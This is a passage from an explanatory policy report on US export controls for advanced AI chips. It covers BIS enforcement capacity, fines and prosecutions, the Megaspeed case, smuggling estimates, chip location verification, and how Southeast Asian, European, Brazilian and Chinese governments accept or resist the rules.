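| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau's budget | $235 million | $450 million |
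| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit's positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. If there were 25 officers that year too, each did about 65 checks on average, or more than one a week. AI chips were only one of the many products they had to check. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

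The bureau as a whole has been shrinking. GAO, the federal audit office, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. This implies that about 430 were left. BIS describes a major increase in enforcement staff during 2026, so the current number may be higher.

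Fewer staff also means slower licensing. According to a July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), license reviews have slowed "to a trickle", while BIS reports an average of 62 days for 2025. Both can be true, because an average of processed applications leaves out those still waiting. Even if its review took the average time, a data center operator that needs a license for its Chinese customers by February 17, 2027, would have to apply by December 17, 2026.

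### Making sellers do the checking

BIS has so few officials that it relies on sellers to investigate their customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), BIS is paying more attention to whether sellers were aware of a "high probability" of a violation, and to warning signs they ignored.

Large suppliers have an incentive to check more than their own records. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) repeats a report that Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Nvidia could ask for this because those companies need its chips, whereas BIS would have had to arrange visits one by one.

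### Fines

BIS imposed $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The comparison makes enforcement look stronger than it was, because 2024 was an unusually weak year. In 2023, Seagate alone had agreed to pay $300 million. Cadence, the California maker of chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025.

BIS can penalize US companies for reexports from abroad, as its largest recent fine shows. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million over chipmaking equipment reexported to a restricted Chinese customer, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, the head of export enforcement, called this the maximum the law allows. The maximum is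 twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, so the equipment was worth about $126 million. Bills in Congress would raise the multiple from two to four and give BIS ten years instead of five to bring a case.

We can infer little from these fines about how well the rules can be enforced on AI chips in foreign data centers. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that almost all of BIS's cases in early 2026 concerned goods sent to SMIC, the Chinese chip foundry. The companies that pay large fines also tend to have US headquarters, or big US businesses that they want to keep. A small server dealer in Johor with no American assets could leave a fine unpaid.

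### Prosecution

Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people the United States can arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) reports charges against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration.

The biggest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through firms in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported, based on anonymous sources, that the unnamed Southeast Asian company in the indictment was based in Bangkok and that US officials suspected Alibaba was one of several final customers. In an older case,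 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Prosecutors can seek extradition, but treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Breaking a US export rule may not be a crime in Malaysia, whereas lying to a bank or a customs officer usually is. In 2020, a Canadian judge ruled that the bank fraud charge against Huawei's Meng Wanzhou met this test, even though Canada did not have the US sanctions on Iran that led to the charge. A data center owner who openly ignores section 744.24 may therefore be harder to extradite than one who lies about it.

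### The Entity List

BIS and its partner agencies can blacklist a company without an arrest or a trial if they conclude that it poses a risk to US security or foreign policy.

If the Singapore owner of the hypothetical data center rents 2,000 H200s to the Chinese lab without a license, it should probably fear being listed most, because no careful supplier will then sell it new chips or even a replacement part. Banks and customers may also leave, though the listing doesn't require them to.

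### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, has been through almost all of this except a trial. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation from October 2025, says Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It bought most of them through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government had blacklisted. Later reports give much larger sums, and Johnson cites one figure of $12 billion in deals.

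Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. Renting to such customers was still legal at the time, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

One suspicion is that some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China. US officials noticed that the company had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, though undisclosed sites or chips in storage could also explain a gap. The other suspicion is that Megaspeed was in substance a Chinese company, so nobody should have sold it the chips without a license. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, Nvidia said that it found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. Former US officials thought Megaspeed's connections should have ruled out the sales anyway. In a letter to the Commerce Department,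 US senator Cotton (2025) treated the diversion as established, but he relied on press reports.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. On June 24, 2025, agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The US government calls this an enforcement action carried out with Singaporean officers. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes the inspection as voluntary and says that was when Singapore first learned of American interest in the company.

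By then, Singapore's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed for four months. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were looking for a local crime, false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. They needed records from the servers' origin and destination, including from Super Micro. The ministry complained on November 12, 2026, that Super Micro had cooperated little and that US authorities had given limited help since July 2025, despite repeated requests.

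The US statement five days later did not address the complaint. American prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence because they were building their own case against Super Micro's co-founder for part of that time, but neither government has given that explanation. Singapore had the same difficulty with an American company that BIS has with foreign ones. In February 2026 its police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the case began.

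On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. By then, Nvidia had refused to supply Megaspeed for 17 months. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister said both countries were still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

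The purchases, the data centers and the blacklisting are established, but diversion to China and hidden Chinese control remain allegations. Neither government had announced charges against Megaspeed by late November.

The case probably also affected when BIS published its rule on remote access, perhaps by hurrying it, but it did not create the policy. BIS announced the rule on November 16, eight days after the press disclosed a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and the former head of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule is 132 pages long, too long to have been written in about a week, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a measure already in preparation that could help the department answer its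 critics.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because the sales go unreported. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gives an expert estimate of "perhaps hundreds of thousands" but no method or range.

In a more careful estimate published in 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied largely on public reports of smuggling and had to guess how many operations had gone undiscovered. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

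The criminal cases provide a rough check on these estimates. If a chip costs about $50,000 including its share of the server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would correspond to 50,000 chips. If the charges are accurate, one network moved five times the think tank's lowest figure for 2024, though over a longer period. Smugglers therefore seem likely to move tens of thousands of chips a year, and the higher estimates are plausible but much less certain. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented legally abroad.

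Asian governments are also finding smuggling cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, they would hold about 7,300 chips.

### Checking a cloud customer

Rules on renting out computing power are harder to enforce than rules against smuggling, which involves a physical object. The operator has to apply the headquarters test to a customer it may know only through a website and a bank account.

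Suppose a Singapore company asks to rent 800 H200s in the Malaysian data center, enough to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. Singapore's company register shows one shareholder, a company in the Cayman Islands, which does not publish its owners. The operator needs to find out:

- who owns the Cayman company, and whether anybody above it is headquartered in China or another D:5 country;
- where the people who run the customer work;
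- whether the customer will use the chips itself or pass the access on to someone else;
- whether it rents more chips in a linked data center;
- whether any of this changes during the contract.

A truthful customer can answer the operator's questions in a few days, but the operator has few of the tools that a police force, or even a bank, has for dealing with an untruthful one. It cannot demand another company's shareholder register, though it can compare the customer's answers with the source of the payments, ask for audited accounts and insist on the right to inspect. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) warns data centers against taking "false comfort" in standard contract clauses and customers' self-certifications.

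Megaspeed illustrates a harder problem, in which every document can be genuine and the company's status is still disputed. Nvidia looked for shareholders in China and reported none. Critics looked at Megaspeed's history, supplier and connections, and concluded that the sales were improper. More paperwork would not settle the disagreement, because BIS has not defined "headquartered" or said how much informal influence makes a company Chinese.

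Resale is the other weak point. If the Singapore customer is a real local business that rents out computing power, the operator can establish exactly who owns it and still not know who trains a model on the chips. To find out, the operator would have to make the customer investigate its own customers, and then trust the results.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help prove its own location. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan would need at least about 19 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 1,900 kilometers away. A slow reply does not show that the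 chip is far away, since the network may just be busy.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary tool will mostly reassure suppliers about honest customers. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, starting within six months of its passage. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it should not be.

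*AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that a congressional committee voted unanimously in early 2026 for a bill that would require location verification in hardware. The requirement does not appear to have become law by early December, and the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

The strongest argument for checking chips remotely is that BIS has only 25 officers. A server in Singapore could check every connected chip in Johor each day, and the officers could visit only the sites where chips had stopped responding, including any that an owner had disconnected. But foreign buyers are suspicious of anything that lets a chip send information to an American company. In July 2025, Chinese regulators cited American proposals for tracking when they summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor". Nvidia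 denied that it did.

Location checks also don't detect remote access. When a Chinese lab rents chips in Malaysia, the checks show only that the chips are in Malaysia.

### Which breaches are easiest to see and stop?

| | How visible is a breach? | How quickly can the home state cut off supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a company owns | Fairly visible, if the host allows someone to count them | New shipments stop at once; installed chips run for years |
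| Rented computing power | Visible mainly to the operator, who may not know the real user | An operator can end access in minutes, but a foreign operator may refuse |
| Models | The developer can see use of an online service; a stolen copy may leave no trace | A developer can close a service the same day; nobody can recall copied weights |
| Staff | Job changes are often public; what people explain to colleagues is not | People can stop work within days but keep what they know |

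Enforcement abroad depends heavily on whose company is involved. When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, it had to deal with only one American developer. To end a Chinese lab's rental in Johor, it has to pressure a Singapore owner, and the lab may finish training its model first. China faces a similar limit with engineers, because it can quickly stop them at Beijing airport but not once they are in Singapore.

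Misuse of rented computing power is harder to detect than a smuggled server but much easier to stop. That is one reason to license some large rentals to Chinese companies and require the operator to report on them. Another is that a lab that cannot rent anywhere has more reason to buy from smugglers. Licensing works only if BIS has enough staff to read the reports.

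## When do other states accept these rules, and when do they resist?

Governments often tell local companies to obey a foreign rule, because disobeying would be expensive, while also trying to get the rule changed. Two days after BIS announced its November 2026 rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On December 6 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia was still negotiating with the United States, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

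The table gives one documented case of each main response.

| Response | Case |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Malaysia tells operators to follow the November 2026 rule |
| Matching controls | The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of their own chipmaking tools in 2023 |
| Bargaining for access | The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiate over AI chips in 2025 |
| Protest | The European Commission objects to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 |
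| Blocking law | The European Union forbids companies to obey certain US sanctions in 1996 |
| Retaliation | China announces rare earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule in 2025 |

### The license requirement for five countries

The November 2026 license requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries, as Morrison Foerster notes. A Malaysian bank that wants to sell its used H200 servers to a local university therefore needs a US license, although neither has any connection to China.

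The five-country requirement, unlike section 744.24, applies no matter who rents the computing power, so an operator cannot avoid it by turning away Chinese customers.

BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It said it would consider restricting imports, adding license requirements for chips, and lowering the countries' status in the US export control system. It could also blacklist foreigners involved in the evasion or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports.

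Import restrictions would hurt far more of Malaysia's economy than its data centers, because Malaysia packages and tests chips for the world market and the United States is one of its largest customers. It is also unclear what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore investigates false customs declarations but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. BIS could regard that as cooperation or as tolerance, and Singapore has no obvious way to find out which in advance.

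### How the five governments responded

Within hours, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", Garekar reported. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Their statement did not question the United States' right to make the rule, and in July Singapore had also declined to challenge China's order on Manus. In both cases it avoided a public quarrel with a much larger country whose business it wants to keep.

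On November 13, three days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia began checking whether imported chips had been re-exported. On November 18 it asked Washington for clarification. It planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the requirements once the United States had formally communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). This suggests that Washington had told Malaysia little beforehand. Local companies were also unsure, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance on how to get a license.

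After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia went further than the listing required. The US listing does not by itself forbid Malaysian landlords from leasing data center space to the seven companies, but Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the trade ministry had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

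But Malaysia also said it could not do everything Washington wanted. On December 1 Johari told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS should soon have many of those names, because suppliers must now either apply for a license or report their sales to exempt US companies. But it may not share them, given Singapore's complaint that US authorities gave it little help with the Megaspeed investigation.

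The same day, Anwar said the United States wanted chips that American companies produce in Malaysia to go only to the United States. Malaysia was prepared to agree to this, he said, but not to similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition. The rule concerns chips entering or changing hands in Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing a demand from wider trade talks. Either way, his principle is that the United States may bind its own companies in Malaysia, but not other countries' companies. The November rule conflicts with that principle because it mostly exempts US companies and restricts everyone else's supplies. Yet Anwar's trade minister had already told operators to comply with it.

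By December 6 Anwar was seeking a common position among Southeast Asian governments and had begun discussing a joint approach with Singapore. He asked two ministers to assess the damage, which he warned could affect tens of thousands of workers.

Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for transshipment to China, and would examine data centers more closely. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also reports that Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. Indonesia had helped with enforcement earlier in the year, when officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no chips.

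### Why Brazil?

Brazil stands out on the list because it is far from the Southeast Asian smuggling routes. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil, and suggests that the most likely one is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, in Ceará state. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to a data center in Ceará for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

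If ByteDance bought the chips itself, its supplier would have needed a US license anyway under the headquarters test. If a Brazilian company bought them and rented them to ByteDance, section 744.24 would normally apply, but BIS exempts recommendation systems from that section. As BIS describes the rule, the exemption does not cover the five-country requirement. Listing Brazil would therefore give BIS a say over a data center that ByteDance used only to recommend videos. This is a possible explanation that BIS has not confirmed.

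Brazil's government is also a customer. Queiroz writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) that the rule could affect a planned federal supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil is trying to attract through a program called Redata. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that the government began by assessing the impact.

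The chip rule arrived during a wider trade dispute. Brazil asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November to examine US tariffs on its products, and the United States blocked the first request on November 24. Brazil was expected to try again in December, when the United States could no longer block it alone, according to Galão (2026), in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*. Although that case is about tariffs, it shows that Brazil is more willing than Singapore or Thailand to confront Washington formally, so a legal challenge to the chip rule would be less surprising from Brazil than from the other four.

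### The investment at stake

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), more than a third of all the investment it approved in that period. Companies do not always build approved projects.

Investors reacted quickly, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company they associate with data centers, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. An anonymous source in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract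 in Southeast Asia might never materialize, but he gave no method, so his figure is best read as a pessimistic guess.

Foreign investment gives Malaysia reasons both to resist and to comply. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. A dispute with Washington over Chinese tenants could put the American investment at risk, but full cooperation could drive away much of the Chinese investment.

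### The complaint about two tiers

The journalist Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment". Local and other non-US operators face strict licensing, while American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Singapore's ministries have been more tactful, but their request for "trusted access for Singapore companies" amounts to asking for treatment closer to what American companies receive.

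The US government has a reasonable argument for exempting American companies, since it can punish them much more easily than small foreign ones. But the exemption is crude. A new American company with no record could buy AI chips without a licensed supplier, while DBS, Singapore's largest bank, would need one despite being strictly supervised at home and having a branch in the United States.

The exemption also divides groups that might otherwise resist together. Johor can still get large American data centers, while the burden falls on local operators and anyone who wanted to own the chips. A government with no significant domestic cloud industry may accept this. Malaysia and Brazil have more to lose because both want their own companies or public bodies to run AI infrastructure.

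### The protest against the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of close partners, and the other 17 faced quotas. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected the day the rule was announced, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. Poland, which depends heavily on the United States for its defense, also objected to being left off the list.

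American companies objected at least as loudly. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it out without proper consultation. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Singapore would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones.

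Critics had time to organize because BIS had published the rule as an interim measure, asked for comments, and delayed most of its requirements until May. BIS abandoned the rule that month, saying it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was almost exactly the foreign governments' complaint. But a new president had taken office by then, and US companies had also lobbied hard for the rule to be dropped, so the reversal cannot be attributed to foreign protests alone.

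The November 2026 rule was harder to organize against than its predecessor. It took effect three days after BIS announced it, and it spared the American cloud companies that had fought the earlier rule. Malaysia and Singapore therefore lack those companies' support, which European governments had in 2025, though Nvidia still has an interest in selling to local operators in both countries.

### Adopting similar controls

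A government can also accept the purpose of a foreign rule and write its own rule. Malaysia did this on July 14, 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, even for chips not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic goods if they know or suspect that someone will misuse them. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

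If Malaysia hoped to prevent those restrictions, it delayed them by sixteen months at most. The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, so it does not stop a Chinese lab from renting them there. It also does not create a register of the chips that arrive, which helps explain why Johari needed to ask Washington for the importers' names. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported in November 2026 that customs and other agencies would help to check past shipments, so the authorities evidently could not rely on permit records alone.

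The Netherlands and Japan had a stronger position because the United States needed their help. After months of talks with Washington, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. Neither government named China in its rule, though China was plainly the main concern.

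Adopting its own controls also let the Dutch government recover some authority. In October 2023 BIS extended US law to shipments of two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines to advanced Chinese plants, even if the machines contained only a trace of US content. The Dutch government began licensing those models itself in September 2024, and ASML then applied for permission to The Hague instead of Washington. The restriction on the company hardly changed, but the Dutch parliament could now question the minister responsible for it.

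ASML still made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, so the controls did not close its largest foreign market. But they strained relations with China. Three days after the Dutch published their rule in June 2023, China announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. China did not describe this as retaliation, but the timing strongly suggested a warning.

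### Blocking laws

The EU adopted its blocking statute in November 1996, in response to US laws that punished foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex, bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue to recover losses those laws cause. A company that would suffer serious harm by not complying with the US laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

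The EU's blocking statute has rarely changed what companies do. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. That August, the EU added them to the list of foreign laws that the statute forbids European companies to follow. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway, because losing access to American banks would have been much worse than any penalty in France.

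Governments have been reluctant to punish companies for obeying US sanctions. Austria opened a case in 2007 against the bank BAWAG for closing Cuban customers' accounts, then dropped it after the bank restored them. In 2021 the EU's top court considered the case of Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court held that a company may normally cancel without giving a reason. If evidence suggests the company was obeying US sanctions, it has to prove otherwise, but a judge must also consider how badly keeping the customer would hurt it.

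The statute worked better as a bargaining tool. The EU combined it with a WTO complaint, and in 1997 the EU and the US reached an understanding on the Cuba law. Until 2019, US presidents kept suspending the law's most disputed provision, which allowed lawsuits against foreign investors in Cuba.

The EU's blocking statute does not protect European companies with AI chips from the US chip controls, because the EU has not put those controls on the statute's list. So a Dutch cloud company that turns away a Chinese customer to comply with section 744.24 does not break the statute.

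China's rules fit the chip controls better. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules for cases in which a foreign law improperly stops a Chinese company from dealing with a company in a third country. The situation is similar when BIS stops a Singapore owner from renting chips to a Chinese lab. The lab must report the problem within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, and the lab can sue anyone who violates that order.

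China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organization or individual to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organizations, and injured parties can sue without waiting for a ministry order. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations against improper foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. These let officials blacklist foreign organizations that promote or help apply such measures.

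China made little use of its 2021 blocking rules until May 2026, when the commerce ministry issued its first order under them, over US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. Such an order is more likely to work for refiners than for AI chips, because Chinese banks and suppliers can keep dealing with refiners if Beijing insists. If an order forced a Singapore owner of AI chips to keep serving a Chinese lab, the owner would lose its next delivery of chips, and the lab would soon be renting outdated machines.

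A lawsuit is a more practical threat. If the owner of the hypothetical Malaysian data center expels the Chinese lab for lack of a US license, the lab could sue in China. A judgment would matter a great deal if the owner had a subsidiary in Shenzhen or was owed money by Chinese customers, and very little otherwise.

### Nexperia

Nexperia shows what can happen when two governments give incompatible orders to a company with important operations in both countries. The Dutch company, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024.

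The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on September 29, 2025, would have extended Wingtech's listing to Nexperia. US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption, according to documents that an Amsterdam court later released.

On September 30 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself power to block decisions at Nexperia. He said he feared the company was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under US pressure. A week later the court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

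China responded on October 4 by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its European output to China for packaging, so the ban blocked chips that European carmakers needed. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of shortages. Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which had begun to ignore their instructions.

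The governments eased the crisis before Nexperia had recovered. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after the Trump-Xi meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. The United States had promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of the same deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). But in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang out of his job.

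The US rule was probably one cause of the Dutch intervention, given the June warning and the one-day gap. It was not the only cause, since the court found its own reasons to doubt how Zhang was running the company. Nexperia risked losing American suppliers if it kept Zhang, but removing him led China to cut off the factory that finished the company's chips.

The Nexperia case also shows a risk in the Netherlands' earlier strategy of writing its own rule. With ASML, that strategy gave the Dutch government control over a product that nobody else could make. But when the government intervened in Nexperia, the company's most easily interrupted production stage was in China, so Beijing could respond within days.

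### What predicts resistance?

The cases differ in five ways that might explain how governments respond: how much the country needs US chips, how much investment it could lose, whether it is treated worse than other countries, whether the US government consulted it, and whether the rule binds its own companies.

| Case | Leverage over the United States | Consulted beforehand? | Worse treatment than others? | Response |
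|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | Strong, through chipmaking tools | Yes, for months | No | Matching controls |
| EU members outside the partner list, 2025 | Moderate, as part of the EU | Apparently little | Yes | Protest |
| Singapore and Malaysia, 2026 | Weak | Apparently little | Yes | Compliance and bargaining |
| China, 2025 | Strong, through rare earths | No | Yes | Retaliation |

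Unequal treatment predicts complaints fairly well, but it does not predict defiance. Poland objected to having a lower status than Germany, and Singapore wants its companies to have access closer to that of their American competitors. Singapore and Malaysia have still continued to tell companies to respect the rule.

Dependence on US chips explains that difference better. Malaysia has no other supplier that could fill its data centers with chips of the same quality, so the United States can punish defiance by refusing licenses. China retaliated in 2025 because American manufacturers needed its rare earths. France could order Dresser to ship compressors in 1982 because the factory already had the technology it needed. If Chinese companies begin exporting good AI chips in large numbers, Malaysia will be better able to resist.

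The amount of investment alone is a poor predictor of whether a state will accept the rules. Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake and has been the most active negotiator of the five, but that investment also discourages it from going further. Where the money comes from seems to matter more. A country whose data centers had mostly Chinese tenants and few American investors would have much less reason to cooperate.

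Consultation probably makes other states more likely to accept the controls, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Washington negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan because it needed their cooperation. That leverage may explain both why they were consulted and why they agreed. If so, consulting Malaysia for six months would not have produced the same support.

Governments seem to care whether a foreign state gives their companies orders, as Anwar's remarks suggest. But the Dutch accepted heavy restrictions on ASML, the country's most valuable company, once the orders came from a Dutch minister. Whether a government accepts restrictions may depend as much on who issues them and who can change them as on which companies they bind.

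BIS is still taking comments on the November rule. It could reduce resistance in Southeast Asia by letting local operators qualify for the treatment that American companies get, in return for inspections and customer records that the host government would also see. Singapore has more or less asked for this, and Malaysia would get the importers' names. If BIS instead adds more countries to the list with three days' notice, it can expect them to protest as the Europeans did in 2025, especially if they are allies with something the United States needs.
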